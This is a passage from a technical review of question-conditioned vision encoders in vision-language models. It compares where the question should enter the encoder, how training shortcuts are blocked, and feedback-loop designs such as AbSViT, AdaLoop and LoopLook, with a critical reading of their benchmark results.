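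In question answering, leaked words are less of a problem because the language model has the question anyway, but they could account for some of the gains. TIE's patches also gather information from the question's words, so some of its visual tokens may contain a copy of the question as well as a better description of the image. This can explain only part of the gain, because TIE keeps most of it with a generic query, which contains nothing from the question to leak.

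### Early layers or late layers

Results differ on where the question should enter the encoder. De Vries and colleagues concluded that modulating every stage works best, while Ganz and colleagues found that adding the question to the early layers hurts performance. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025) provide a third set of results with *TabFlash*, a model for answering questions about pictures of tables. They add question tokens to the encoder's self-attention much as QA-ViT does, but also lightly fine-tune the encoder. The scores below are accuracy in per cent, except that TabFlash's average covers seven benchmarks, one of which measures overlap with a reference text.

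| Study and benchmark | No question in the encoder | Early layers only | Late layers only | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Vries and colleagues, VQA | 56.12 | not tested | 57.68 | 58.56 |
| Ganz and colleagues, VQA v2 | 70.0 | 67.9 | 72.0 | 69.5 |
| Ganz and colleagues, TextVQA | 44.7 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 45.9 |
| TabFlash, average of seven | not tested | 44.8 | 48.8 | 43.4 |

De Vries and colleagues' results only weakly support injecting the question early. Modulating the last of the four stages added 1.56 points, including the third added another 0.61, and including the first two added a further 0.27 in total. They advise modulating only the last two stages when computing power is limited.

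Early injection helped them, or at least did no harm, but it did a lot of harm in the other two studies, and the wiring may be the reason. Their predicted changes start near zero, so training can leave an early layer alone if the question doesn't help there. In QA-ViT, question tokens compete with patches for attention from the first training step, in frozen layers that can't adjust to them. At that depth a patch vector represents little more than colours and edges, which are hard to match with a word like "provident". Frozen layers can't be the only cause, though, because early injection also hurt TabFlash, whose encoder could adjust a little.

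TIE adds the question to every layer and still improves performance, perhaps because its whole encoder was trained on 37 million images. But Thirukovalluru and colleagues didn't compare adding the question to early layers with adding it to late ones, so adding it only to the upper layers might have worked as well or better.

Some questions may need early injection more than others. In *Modulating Bottom-Up and Top-Down Visual Processing via Language-Conditional Filters*, Kesen, Can and colleagues (2022) tested two tasks that require an output for every part of an image: outlining the object that a phrase describes, and colouring a picture according to a text. They used language to control the filters on the way up from pixels to high-level features, on the way back down to a full-size output, or both. Controlling both paths worked best on each task, and the upward path helped most when the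 phrase contained words for simple visual properties such as colours. This makes sense because early layers represent colour directly. Questions about documents and tables depend on reading, which happens in later layers.

TabFlash scores highest, with an average of 50.3, when it injects the question more often in deeper layers. Kim and colleagues describe this arrangement as starting sparsely in the early layers, but they list layers 11, 14, 17, 19, 21 and 23 of 24, so the first ten never receive the question. Injecting it at every fourth layer from the bottom up scored 49.0, slightly better than injecting it at all of the last eight. Frequent injection seems to hurt performance more than occasional early injection. The method adds only 0.4% more computation for one question, and, as with QA-ViT, a system can reuse the output of the layers below the first injection for the next question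 about the same image.

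## Constraints that force the encoder to use the question

Giving the question to the encoder doesn't guarantee that the encoder will learn to use it well. If one set of features works well enough for every question, training may leave the question with almost no influence. The model may also learn to guess answers from the question's wording alone, and questions it can answer without the image teach the encoder little. Or the encoder may copy the question's words into the visual features, much as captions leaked through Stable Diffusion in experiments by Agarwal and colleagues. Researchers have tried to prevent these shortcuts by changing the data, the network's architecture or the training task.

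### Answering without looking

The first version of the VQA dataset made it easy to guess answers without looking at the image. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) found that "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" was the right answer to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question starting "Do you see a" would have scored 87%. People had written the questions while looking at the photographs, so they rarely asked about an object, such as a clock tower, unless it was there.

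To measure how well a model could guess answers without seeing the images, Goyal and colleagues trained one on the questions alone. It scored 48.2%, while the best model with images scored 60.4%. They then built VQA v2. For each question, workers looked through 24 photographs similar to the original for one where the question still made sense but had a different answer. A model that receives only the question gives the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong.

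The balancing was incomplete. Workers found no suitable photograph for 22% of the questions, and about 9% of the new pairs had the same answer. When trained and tested on the new data, the question-only model scored 43.0% and the best model 59.1%, so the image's contribution grew from 12 points to 16. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) introduced a harder test, VQA-CP, which redistributes the questions so that the common answers in training differ from those in testing. All the existing models in its comparison did much worse on this test.

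Models can still guess many answers without the image. GPT-4o (2024) correctly answers 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU without the images, according to *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025). In *MIRAGE*, Asadi and colleagues (2026) define a model's mirage score as its accuracy without the images divided by its accuracy with them. The score was above one half for every frontier model and benchmark they tested, meaning that accuracy without the images was larger than the gain from adding them. Some of that accuracy is luck, since random guessing earns 25% on questions with four options. Asadi and colleagues suspect that models may also make up visual evidence when an image is present, and *Mirage Probes* (2026) examines this hypothesis in the models' internal representations.

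Benchmarks can be made harder to answer without the images. On the basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), open models lost between 34 and 61 percentage points without the images. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model without the images passed only 4 of 522 tasks on all three attempts. It passed 67 at least once, mostly through luck on questions with two plausible answers. The wording of a few questions hinted at the answer. For example, one asked what had recently created a muddy channel that rescue workers were clearing, and the model guessed a flash flood.

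### Letting the question choose but not write

Hudson and Manning (2018), in *Compositional Attention Networks for Machine Reasoning*, restricted how the question can affect visual information. Their MAC network answers questions from CLEVR, the computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes that Perez and colleagues used to test FiLM. A pretrained network and two further layers turn the image into a 14 × 14 grid of vectors without using the question. The MAC network then works through 12 reasoning steps, keeping two vectors. The control vector comes from the question, and the memory vector collects what the network has found in the image. Each step goes as follows:

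1. The network takes a weighted average of the question's words, which becomes the new control vector. It might mostly represent "the tiny blue block".
2. It scores the 196 image vectors by their relevance to the control vector and the current memory, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the image vectors.
3. It combines this average with the old memory to make the new memory.

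In one example, the network finds a blue block, then the sphere in front of it, and finally the purple cylinder that the question is about. The question doesn't mention the cylinder's colour, so the network can find the cylinder only by finding the other objects first.

Write $k_j$ for the image vectors, $w_{ij}$ for their weights in step $i$, and $m_i$ for the memory. Then

$$r_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,k_j, \qquad m_i = W[r_i, m_{i-1}] + b,$$

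where $W$ and $b$ are learned and don't depend on the question. The question affects the memory only by changing the weights. If all 196 image vectors were identical, $r_i$ would be the same for any weights that add up to one, so the memory would be the same whatever the question. The network can't simply copy the question's words into the memory. FiLM has no such protection, because it adds an offset computed from the question to every feature, even in a blank image. QA-ViT, TIE and SteerViT also add vectors computed from text to the patches.

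Two optional parts of the MAC network loosen the restriction a little. They let the control vector determine how much of the earlier memories to keep, so the question could affect the memory even if the image were blank. Hudson and Manning got almost the same accuracy on CLEVR without these parts.

The network reached 98.9% accuracy on CLEVR, compared with 97.7% for FiLM. With a tenth of the training data, it reached 85.5%, while the other leading models scored between 49.0% and 54.9%. Using one vector for both control and memory lowered accuracy to 93.75% with all the training data, and by about 20 points with a tenth of it.

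But the restriction doesn't rule out guessing, because the final layer receives the question as well as the memory and could learn to answer from the question alone. Removing the question from that layer isn't a good solution, since some questions contain information with no counterpart in the image. With a tenth of the data, removing it lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Guessing has limited success on CLEVR, where a question-only model scores 46.8%. The MAC network's encoder also doesn't receive the question. An encoder could follow the same restriction if the question changed only the attention weights among the patches and added nothing to their vectors.

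### Teaching models where people look

Another idea was to show models which parts of an image people use. For about 6% of the VQA questions, researchers had given people a blurred photograph and recorded which areas they sharpened to answer. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) used these records to train Anderson and colleagues' model, which weights object regions by the question.

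Training the attention weights to match human attention records didn't improve accuracy on VQA-CP, which was 39.37%, compared with 39.49% before. Later layers could still ignore the regions that the model attended to. HINT, which Selvaraju and colleagues proposed instead, constrains each region's influence on the answer. It computes how much the correct answer's score would change if the region's features changed slightly, and penalises the model whenever it ranks two regions in a different order of importance than people did. This raised accuracy to 46.73%.

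Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with the wrong regions. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training | VQA-CP, training questions | VQA-CP, test questions | VQA v2, validation questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra supervision | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, regions people used | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, regions people did not use | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
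| HINT, random regions, new in every pass | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| Penalty for any confident answer, on 1% of the data | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

Training with random regions raised accuracy on VQA-CP as much as training with the relevant ones. Models score higher on VQA-CP when they rely less on which answers were common in training, and almost any disturbance to training reduces that reliance. This also explains why accuracy fell on VQA v2, where the same answers are common in training and testing. For questions HINT answered correctly, the most influential region was among the three most relevant only about 30% of the time. That was still higher than with the wrong regions, so the human records did make the model use relevant regions somewhat more, but this didn't cause the higher VQA-CP score.

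### Marking what a phrase refers to

Captions create a different shortcut. An encoder trained to match the caption it receives as input can do so most easily by copying the caption and ignoring the image. FLAIR's mismatched pairs were one way to block such shortcuts. A more direct way is to train the encoder to produce something the text doesn't contain.

Ruthardt and colleagues did this by training SteerViT to mark the patches of an image that show what a phrase refers to. They started with a frozen 12-layer DINOv2 encoder and added cross-attention to the phrase's words in every other layer. The additions have 21 million parameters, and their influence starts at zero, as with QA-ViT's gate.

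The training data contain 162,000 images and 2.28 million phrases, or about 14 per image. An encoder that ignored the phrase would mark the same patches for every phrase about an image. Copying the phrase into every patch wouldn't help either, because the phrase usually doesn't reveal where the object is. Some phrases do, such as "the man on the left", but one of the datasets leaves them out.

To test SteerViT, they took 100 photographs of each of six types of scene and used an image editor to make five versions of every photograph, each with a different object added. Given a kitchen with a fruit bowl, a model had to find another kitchen with a fruit bowl among 495 images, 99 of which had one. The encoder received the same phrase for every image, in this case a description of the bowl. Plain DINOv2, which can't use the phrase, picked a correct image 43.7% of the time, because its image vector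 mostly represents the kitchen. SteerViT was right 96.0% of the time.

They also tried adding the phrase's vector to the finished image vectors of CLIP and SigLIP, which improved accuracy by only 0.02%. This result follows almost entirely from arithmetic. If $a$ and $b$ are two image vectors and $t$ is the phrase's vector, then $(a + t) - (b + t) = a - b$, so adding $t$ doesn't change the distance between the images. The result is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that text can't steer features after encoding.

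A fairer comparison is with a version that uses the phrase only after the last layer but has learned how to use it. The retrieval accuracies, in per cent, for three pretrained encoders were:

| Use of the phrase | DINOv2 | SigLIP | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not used | 43.7 | 38.3 | 21.8 |
| After the last layer, trained | 93.3 | 75.4 | 41.0 |
| Inside the encoder | 96.0 | 91.3 | 74.9 |

With DINOv2, using the phrase late worked almost as well as using it earlier. DINOv2's patch vectors must therefore already contain information about the fruit bowl, even though its single vector for the whole image mostly omits it. Using the phrase earlier mattered much more for MAE, which is trained to fill in hidden parts of images and whose features contain less information about what objects are.

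Early use also mattered for recognising one particular object, such as someone's own mug. With a detailed description of the object, SteerViT scored 58.1 (higher is better), compared with 36.6 for late use of the same description and 29.6 for plain DINOv2. The comparison with late use better isolates the effect of early use, because the description itself supplies a lot of information about the object. With only a general word like "mug", SteerViT scored 27.9, slightly worse than plain DINOv2.

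SteerViT passed the kind of control that HINT failed. When Ruthardt and colleagues gave it a phrase for the wrong object, its retrieval accuracy fell by 48.3 points to about 48%, close to that of plain DINOv2, so its gain over DINOv2 depended on having the right phrase.

An encoder that specialises in locating phrases might become worse at other tasks. SteerViT kept 98.8% of DINOv2's average score over seven tests of classification, segmentation and action recognition. Its accuracy rose from 89.1% to 94.3% on dog breeds but fell from 83.8% to 77.7% on car models, which means over a third more errors. Prompts such as "the dog" or "the car" also gave SteerViT some help. Multiplying the strength of the added layers by 0.6 after training gave features that were slightly better than DINOv2's and could still be steered well.

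The training task matters too. When the model had to mark only the area around the object's centre instead of the whole object, retrieval hardly changed (95.2%), but the average on the three classification tests fell from 87.7% to 80.4%. Marking the whole object requires each patch to match the description, which seems to preserve more visual information. None of these tests connects SteerViT to a language model, so it's unclear how much it would improve the answers of a full vision-language model.

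### Training on answers instead of captions

LIVE, which Chengzhi Mao, Xudong Lin and Wen-Sheng Chu of Google describe in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, learns from questions and answers. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash write questions and answers about photographs from ImageNet, which gave 16.4 million triplets of image, question and answer. A frozen text encoder turns the question into a vector, which joins the patches at the input of a SigLIP vision encoder. Training then adjusts the whole vision encoder so that its output is close to the vector of the right answer. For image and question $i$ and answer $j$, the loss is

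$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-y_{ij}\,(t\, z_i \cdot a_j + b)\right)}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the encoder's output, $a_j$ is the answer's vector, $t$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer belongs to that image and question and −1 if it doesn't.

Since the answer differs from the question, copying the question no longer gives a perfect score, but it can still help a lot. For example, one training question asks for the colour of a snowmobile, and the answer is that it is mostly blue and white. Training compares each output with the answers for a batch of 8,192 triplets, and few of the others are likely to mention a snowmobile. An encoder that ignored the photograph and produced a vector for "snowmobile" would rule out nearly all of them. Including the same question with several different images and answers in each batch, as in VQA v2, would make this shortcut much less useful.

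The paper's main result is 76.3% on MMVP-VLM, the version of MMVP in which models match images to descriptions, compared with 37.0% for the original SigLIP encoder. The comparison has several problems:

- SigLIP received no question. LIVE received questions that Mao and colleagues wrote for the benchmark. For a pair of descriptions of a minion with and without its tongue out, the question is whether its tongue is out. This doesn't reveal the answer, but it directs the encoder to the right detail.
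- The scoring appears to differ. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, which supplied SigLIP's figure, a pair counts only if both matches are right, so guessing earns 25%. There are 15 pairs per visual pattern, so every score must be a multiple of one fifteenth. LIVE's scores of 76.7% and 83.3% on two of the patterns are impossible under that rule, but they match 23 and 25 correct out of 30. LIVE's figures therefore seem to count each image separately, which is consistent with the 50% that Mao and colleagues give as the chance level.

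If LIVE was right for 76.3% of the images, it was right for both images in between 52.6% and 76.3% of the pairs. Its lead over SigLIP under the stricter rule is then between about 16 and 39 points.

Most of that lead may come from training on millions of detailed answers rather than from the question. With a smaller encoder, LIVE scored 69.5% on the same benchmark with specific questions and 65.1% when the prompt was always "Caption the image." TIE similarly kept most of its gain with a generic query.

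On GQA, replacing the question with a neutral prompt lowered LIVE's accuracy from 67.4% to 13.1%. Mao and colleagues take this as proof that vision encoders need specific questions, but LIVE has no language model after the encoder to read the question. It picks the candidate answer whose vector is closest to the encoder's output. With a neutral prompt, the question never enters the system, so nothing indicates which of many true statements about the image the output should match. The original encoder, which doesn't receive the question either, scores about the same, at 14.4%.

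Two of the baselines on GQA received the question. One added the question vector to the image vector and scored 20.8%, and the other attached the question to each candidate answer and scored 19.8%. Neither was trained to use the question this way, so they are weak baselines. SteerViT's results show how much training can matter, since using the phrase late had no effect until the model was trained to do so, after which it nearly matched using the phrase early.

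The paper also lacks a version of LIVE trained on questions and answers without the images. Such a version might do well on GQA because the questions often contain a lot of information about the image, as Mao and colleagues acknowledge. They used only 500 GQA questions, which leaves a margin of error of about four points either way. Differences of less than a point between adding the question at the first, fourth or eighth layer therefore mean little.

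A test with misleading labels gives better evidence that the question directs what LIVE encodes. Mao and colleagues wrote the name of one ImageNet category on a photograph of another. When prompted to read the text, LIVE was correct 39.0% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the original encoder. When prompted to ignore the text and name the object, LIVE scored 51.5% and the original encoder 48.3%. LIVE's features for the same photograph therefore depended on the prompt, although the prompt to ignore the text improved accuracy much less.

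### Seeing what the question mentions

An encoder that depends heavily on the question may make the opposite mistake and represent objects that aren't in the image. If someone asks what colour the frying pan is and there is no pan on the stove, the encoder might produce features that suggest one. A question-blind encoder can't make this mistake, because its features don't depend on the question.

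That independence is useful. *NoLan* (2026) examined cases from the POPE benchmark in which LLaVA-1.5 had reported objects that weren't there. Comparing the output of the model's CLIP encoder with the vector for "A photo of a [object]" showed with high accuracy whether the object was present. The encoder's output contained the right information, and the error arose in the language model.

Suppose that when people ask about a frying pan, the image contains one three times out of four, so the question alone gives odds of 3 to 1 that there is a pan. In one image the stove looks empty, and an encoder that doesn't see the question produces features that are ten times as likely without a pan as with one. Together these give odds of 0.3 to 1, or a 23% chance of a pan. If the question also biases the encoder toward features that indicate a pan, so that its features are only twice as likely without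 one, the odds become 1.5 to 1, or 60%. A language model that treats these features as evidence independent of the question counts the question twice.

The training of SteerViT and LIVE could encourage this error. In SteerViT's training, every phrase refers to something in the image. The marks on the patches also come from a softmax, so they add up to one and the model can't leave every patch unmarked. A model that could see the photograph wrote LIVE's questions, much like the people who asked about clock towers only when they could see one. An encoder trained on such questions could learn that whatever a question mentions is probably in the image.

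Neither paper tests specifically for absent objects or false premises, but some of their results bear on the problem. In SteerViT's retrieval test, 396 of the 495 images didn't contain the object in the phrase. If the encoder had produced a fruit bowl's features in every kitchen, it couldn't have found the right images 96% of the time. LIVE was right for 76.7% of the images on the MMVP pattern about whether a feature is present, such as the minion's tongue. An encoder that always confirmed the feature would get 50%. Mao and colleagues also show LIVE correctly matching a question about the colour of some ink to an answer that the colour isn't visible, but this is a single, selected example.

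These results are encouraging, but they don't show how a language model would use the features. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, the language model partly repeated a false caption that had leaked through the features.

*Hidden in Plain Sight: Reasoning in Underspecified and Misspecified Scenarios for Multimodal LLMs* (2025), unrelated to Fu and colleagues' similarly titled work, describes how to build a proper test. An AI model receives an image, picks an object that would normally be in such a scene but isn't, and writes a request that assumes the object is there without hinting that it's missing. For an image of a stove without cookware, the object might be a frying pan.

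A researcher could give such requests to a conditioned encoder, then add the pan with an image editor and repeat the requests. A probe on the features would measure how often the encoder correctly signals a pan and how often it signals one that isn't there. Both rates matter because boosting a category too strongly in Lindsay and Miller's network raised false alarms as well as correct detections. With SteerViT, a researcher could also vary the strength of the added layers to find the setting that detects small objects with the fewest false alarms.

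Training could address the problem directly. SteerViT could learn from phrases that match nothing in the image if its softmax had an extra option for "none of the patches", similar to the empty token in FLAIR's pooling layer. LIVE could learn from questions about missing objects, with answers stating that the objects are missing. The easiest way to produce these questions would be to pair each photograph with a question written for a similar photograph, and keep only the pairs where the object is absent.

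## Feedback loops that send later results back to earlier visual layers

An encoder that receives the question in a single pass has to act on it before finding anything in the image. Suppose someone photographs four cups on a kitchen worktop and asks what colour the cup next to the toaster is. A single pass can favour the right cup only if some layers find the toaster early enough for later layers to use its position. With feedback, the encoder could find the toaster in one pass and process the area beside it differently in the next.

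Feedback gives earlier layers the results of a previous pass, whereas conditioning gives them the question. QA-ViT and TIE use conditioning without feedback. *TDAM* (Jaiswal, Fernando and Tan, 2021) adds feedback to an image classifier that takes only an image as input. In each block of layers, a small network uses the block's input and output to compute a vector called a searchlight. The searchlight scales the channels of the input, then its locations, and the block runs again on the result. This improved ResNet-50 by 5% at locating objects it had been trained only to name.

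A second pass also adds computation, and deeper networks often perform better regardless of how they use the extra depth. An improvement is therefore evidence for goal-directed feedback only if the full model beats both a single pass that receives the question and an equal number of passes that don't receive it.

### Perception as inference

Shi and colleagues base their model, AbSViT, on analysis by synthesis, the idea that perceiving means working out what scene could have produced an image. In Bayesian terms, perception picks the scene description $z$ that maximises

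$$p(I \mid z)\,p(z),$$

where $p(I \mid z)$ measures how well the description explains the image $I$, and the prior $p(z)$ is how likely the description was beforehand. Suppose a blurry metal object on the worktop could be a kettle or a toaster, and the image fits a kettle slightly better (0.5 against 0.4). With equal priors, the kettle wins. If a question about a toaster raises the toaster's prior to 0.8, the products are 0.10 for the kettle and 0.32 for the toaster. A goal can act as a prior in this way, and it can also mislead, as a question about a missing frying pan might.

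A network has many layers, so Shi and colleagues apply the rule to each of them. Let $z_\ell$ be the features at layer $\ell$, and let a decoder $g_\ell$ predict them from the layer above. Each layer builds its features from a set of templates, $z_\ell = T u$, where $u$ says how strongly it uses each template. Using many templates costs a penalty $\lambda$. The terms of the log probability that involve this layer are

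$$-\tfrac12\lVert z_{\ell-1}-g_{\ell-1}(z_\ell)\rVert^2 \;-\; \tfrac12\lVert z_\ell-g_\ell(z_{\ell+1})\rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda\lVert u\rVert_1.$$

The features should predict the layer below, agree with the prediction from the layer above, and use few templates. For linear decoders, expanding the first square gives a reward for features that point along a signal $s_{\text{up}}$ from the layer below, and a penalty $r(u)$ on the size of the downward prediction. Writing $s_{\text{down}}$ for $g_\ell(z_{\ell+1})$ and completing the square turns the layer's task into

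$$\min_u \;\tfrac12\lVert Tu-(s_{\text{up}}+s_{\text{down}})\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert u\rVert_1 + r(u).$$

Without $s_{\text{down}}$ and $r$, this is sparse reconstruction, or rebuilding a signal from as few templates as possible. The top-down signal changes what the layer has to rebuild, and therefore which templates it uses. Suppose each template stands for an object, and the signal from below matches the kettle with strength 1.2 and the toaster with strength 1.1. Let $\lambda = 1$, let the templates be perpendicular and of length one, and ignore $r$. The best activation for each template is then the amount by which its match strength exceeds $\lambda$, which is 0.2 for the kettle and 0.1 for the toaster. A top-down signal of 0.5 for the toaster raises its activation to 0.6 and leaves the kettle's at 0.2.

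Earlier work had shown that self-attention, under some constraints, solves much the same problem without the sparsity penalty. The values are the signal to rebuild, and the queries and keys define the templates. The theory therefore implies that the top-down signal should be added to the values, not to the queries or keys.

### The four steps of AbSViT

AbSViT processes each image and question as follows:

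1. The image passes through an ordinary vision transformer, which produces an output vector $z_i$ for each patch.
2. The model multiplies each $z_i$ by $\alpha\,\text{sim}(\xi, z_i)$. Here $\xi$ is a single vector for the question, $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity with negative values set to zero, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the feedback.
3. Linear decoders, one per layer, carry the reweighted vectors back down from the last layer to the first.
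4. The image passes through the transformer again. Each attention layer now adds the signal from its decoder to its values and computes queries and keys as usual.

The queries and keys still change indirectly, because each layer after the first receives features that the signal has already altered. One extra loss trains each decoder to reconstruct a layer's features from those of the layer above, and another aligns the question's vector with the image's output.

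Like Hudson and Manning's MAC network, this design lets the question choose among visual features but not add information to them. In AbSViT, the question only sets a multiplier for each patch, and everything that returns to the earlier layers comes from the image's own features, so little returns if no patch resembles a toaster. This limits the method, because the first pass has to represent the toaster well enough for the question to match it. Shi and colleagues also point out that multiplying whole patches can't separate two objects that overlap transparently.

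They tested AbSViT inside METER, a system with separate image and text encoders and a module that merges them. The table gives the percentage accuracy on VQA v2 and the percentage of Flickr30K captions for which the system ranked the right image first.

| Image encoder | VQA v2 | Image retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vision transformer | 67.89 | 42.40 |
| Output reweighted by the question, no second pass | 67.87 | 42.52 |
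| Second pass, signal not reweighted by the question | 67.99 | 42.04 |
| Question weights applied as a mask on the values | 67.53 | 41.89 |
| AbSViT | 68.72 | 45.28 |

Reweighting and a second pass each did little alone, but combining them clearly helped, as one would expect if goal-directed feedback were responsible. Shi and colleagues suggest that reweighting the output added nothing because METER's merging module can already do that.

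The gains were small compared with those from better pretraining. In the same comparison, a CLIP encoder with no feedback scored 69.69% on VQA v2 and 49.86% on retrieval. At base size, AbSViT also more than doubled the floating-point operations per image, from 17.2 to 38.9 billion.

Feedback also improved ImageNet classification, where there is no question to guide the model. Here $\xi$ was a learned vector that stayed the same for every image. With the smallest transformer, a second pass without reweighting raised accuracy from 72.5% to 73.4%, and the full design reached 74.1%. Adding the signal to the queries and keys as well as the values gave 73.3%, which supports the recommendation to change only the values. With the base-size transformer, the full design raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

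Shi and colleagues had to raise the feedback strength by hand, from $\alpha = 1$ in pretraining to $\alpha = 10$ for questions and retrieval. At $\alpha = 1$, a prompt for the bird in a picture of a bird and a dog left both animals highlighted. They attribute this to pretraining on ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show one object and come with no goal, so the model had little training in selecting between objects. The lack of a sparsity penalty may also contribute. The theory includes one, but they set its weight $\lambda$ to zero because self-attention has no sparsity constraint. In the kettle example, this would change the activations from 0.2 and 0.6 to 1.2 and 1.6. The toaster's activation would still be higher, but only about 1.3 times the other instead of 3 times.

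### What repeating a layer adds

AbSViT runs the whole encoder twice. Newer designs repeat only a span of layers, sending the output of the last layer in the span back to the first. Han and colleagues work out what such a loop can do that modulating a single pass can't. A transformer layer adds an update $F(x)$ to its input $x$, so applying it twice gives approximately

$$x + 2F(x) + J_F(x)\,F(x),$$

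where $J_F$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$. Modulation can produce the first two terms by doubling the size of the update. The last term exists because the second update starts from a state that has already moved.

A corridor in a maze shows how a second pass differs from a stronger single pass. Suppose three cells in a row have states (1, 0, 0), with only the entrance marked as reachable, and each update adds to every cell the value of the cell on its left. One pass gives (1, 1, 0), and a second gives (1, 2, 1), so the third cell is now marked as reachable. A single pass with a doubled update gives (1, 2, 0), which marks the middle cell more strongly but doesn't reach the third. Real attention layers can connect distant patches directly, so this example exaggerates the need for loops, but a long path may still take several steps to trace.

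The argument makes no use of the question. It predicts that loops should help with tasks that need successive steps, whatever the goal. Han and colleagues tested this with AdaLoop, which repeats 12 frozen layers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's encoder up to three times. They trained it on 600,000 computer-generated puzzles of six kinds, such as tracing tangled paths and solving mazes, together with 100,000 ordinary examples. The layers received either no modulation, modulation computed from the same empty question every time, or modulation computed from the real question. The accuracies on new puzzles, in per cent, were:

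| Modulation of the repeated layers | Single pass | Looped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9 | 50.9 |
| Same for every question | 57.8 | 60.9 |
| Computed from the question | 60.0 | 64.6 |

Plain looping added only one point. Han and colleagues explain that each pretrained layer learned to work at a particular depth, so it doesn't work well on features it has already processed. Modulation seems to adapt the layers to reprocessing features. More than half of the full model's 14.7-point gain came from a single pass with modulation that ignored the question.

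Looping added 3.1 points without the question and 4.6 with it. Using the real question added 2.2 points in a single pass and 3.7 in the loop. Both the question and the extra depth from looping therefore helped. The evidence that they help each other is weaker, because it rests on a 1.5-point difference and each score, measured on 3,600 puzzles, has a margin of error of about 1.6 points. The question may also have acted mainly as a label for the kind of puzzle, because each kind comes with its own type of question.

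Looping models take more computation to train, and their average advantage on puzzles disappears when a single-pass model gets roughly the same amount. With that extended training, a single-pass model with question modulation averaged 49.9% on familiar and unfamiliar puzzles, against 48.5% for AdaLoop. However, the single-pass model lost more of its general skills, scoring 71.6% on MMBench compared with AdaLoop's 75.5%.

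AdaLoop showed no consistent gain over ordinary fine-tuning on general benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it scored 51.1% on MMStar and 75.5% on MMBench, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 51.7% and 77.1%. Han and colleagues ran these tests with a single pass, so the results don't show how looping would affect performance on ordinary questions.

Larger models can also solve many of the puzzles by reasoning in words. Without training on the puzzles, Gemini 4 Argon scored 86.1% on a tenth of the same test set, with responses averaging about 6,100 tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.2%, averaging about 2,900 tokens.

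### LoopLook

Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Loop to Look Better*, tested looping on ordinary questions. Their system, LoopLook, also repeats encoder layers, but it chooses the number of loops for each image and can use different loops for different patches. It works as follows in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose encoder has 32 layers:

1. Layers 0 to 16 run once and produce a vector for each patch.
2. A small network combines the average of the question's word vectors, the average of the current patch vectors and a marker for the loop number. From these it computes scales and shifts for layers 17 to 30, which is feature-wise modulation.
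3. Layers 17 to 30 run with this modulation. Their output becomes the new set of patch vectors.
4. An exit gate computes a probability of stopping from the same three kinds of information. If it exceeds 0.4, the loop ends. Otherwise, steps 2 and 3 repeat, up to four loops in all.
5. For each patch, a router mixes the vectors from the completed loops. The last encoder layer and the projector then turn the result into visual tokens.

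The patch vectors contain the previous loop's results at each location, and the modulation also depends on the average of these vectors. LoopLook therefore uses both feedback and conditioning.

The mixing step combines the stopping probabilities with the router's score $g_{i,r}$ for each patch $i$ at each loop $r$. If $s_r$ is the probability of stopping at loop $r$ after reaching it, then the overall probability of stopping there is $\pi_r = s_r\prod_{t<r}(1-s_t)$. The weight of loop $r$ for patch $i$ is proportional to $\pi_r e^{g_{i,r}}$. Suppose the gate gives $s_1 = 0.3$ and $s_2 = 0.5$, so the encoder stops after two loops. Then $\pi_1 = 0.3$ and $\pi_2 = 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.35$. A patch of plain wall with scores of 1 and 0 gets 70% of its vector from the first loop, while a patch on the toaster with scores of 0 and 2 gets 90% from the second.

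Ye and colleagues trained the new parts on 100,000 question-answering examples. They also trained small low-rank corrections to the encoder's weights and kept the language model frozen. During training, the encoder always ran all four loops, and a penalty on the expected number of loops trained the gate to stop early.

The average score over eight benchmarks rose for all four models tested: from 59.3% to 63.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 63.3% to 65.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B, from 62.1% to 65.3% for InternVL3.5-4B, and from 45.2% to 48.5% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the largest gains, 8.6 points on MMStar and 8.1 on HallusionBench, which tests models on visual illusions and misleading pictures. The only drop among the 32 combinations of model and benchmark was 3.4 points, for Qwen3-VL-4B on BabyVision, a set of basic visual puzzles.

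These comparisons are with the original models, which had no further training. The ablations, all on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, are more informative. The scores below are averages over MMStar, HallusionBench and V*, which asks about small details in large photographs. The top-left entry is ordinary fine-tuning, with slightly more trainable weights than LoopLook and at least as much training computation.

| | One pass | Up to four loops |
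|---|---|---|
| Encoder does not receive the question | 63.7 | 63.8 |
| Encoder receives the question | 64.1 | 68.5 |

Using the question in a single pass added 0.4 points, looping without the question added 0.1, and combining the two added 4.8. This is the strongest evidence so far that goal-directed feedback can produce gains that neither conditioning nor extra depth produces alone.

The size of the effect depends on the baseline. Ordinary fine-tuning scored only 61.5 with a shorter training run, and compared with that score, the question alone and looping alone would each appear to add more than two points. Combining them still adds more than the sum of their separate gains. Sample size is a problem mainly for V*, which has 191 questions, so the 4.7-point drop from removing the question from the encoder amounts to nine questions. The same change lowered the score on MMStar, which has 1,500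 questions, by 5.7 points, and that drop is much less likely to be due to chance.

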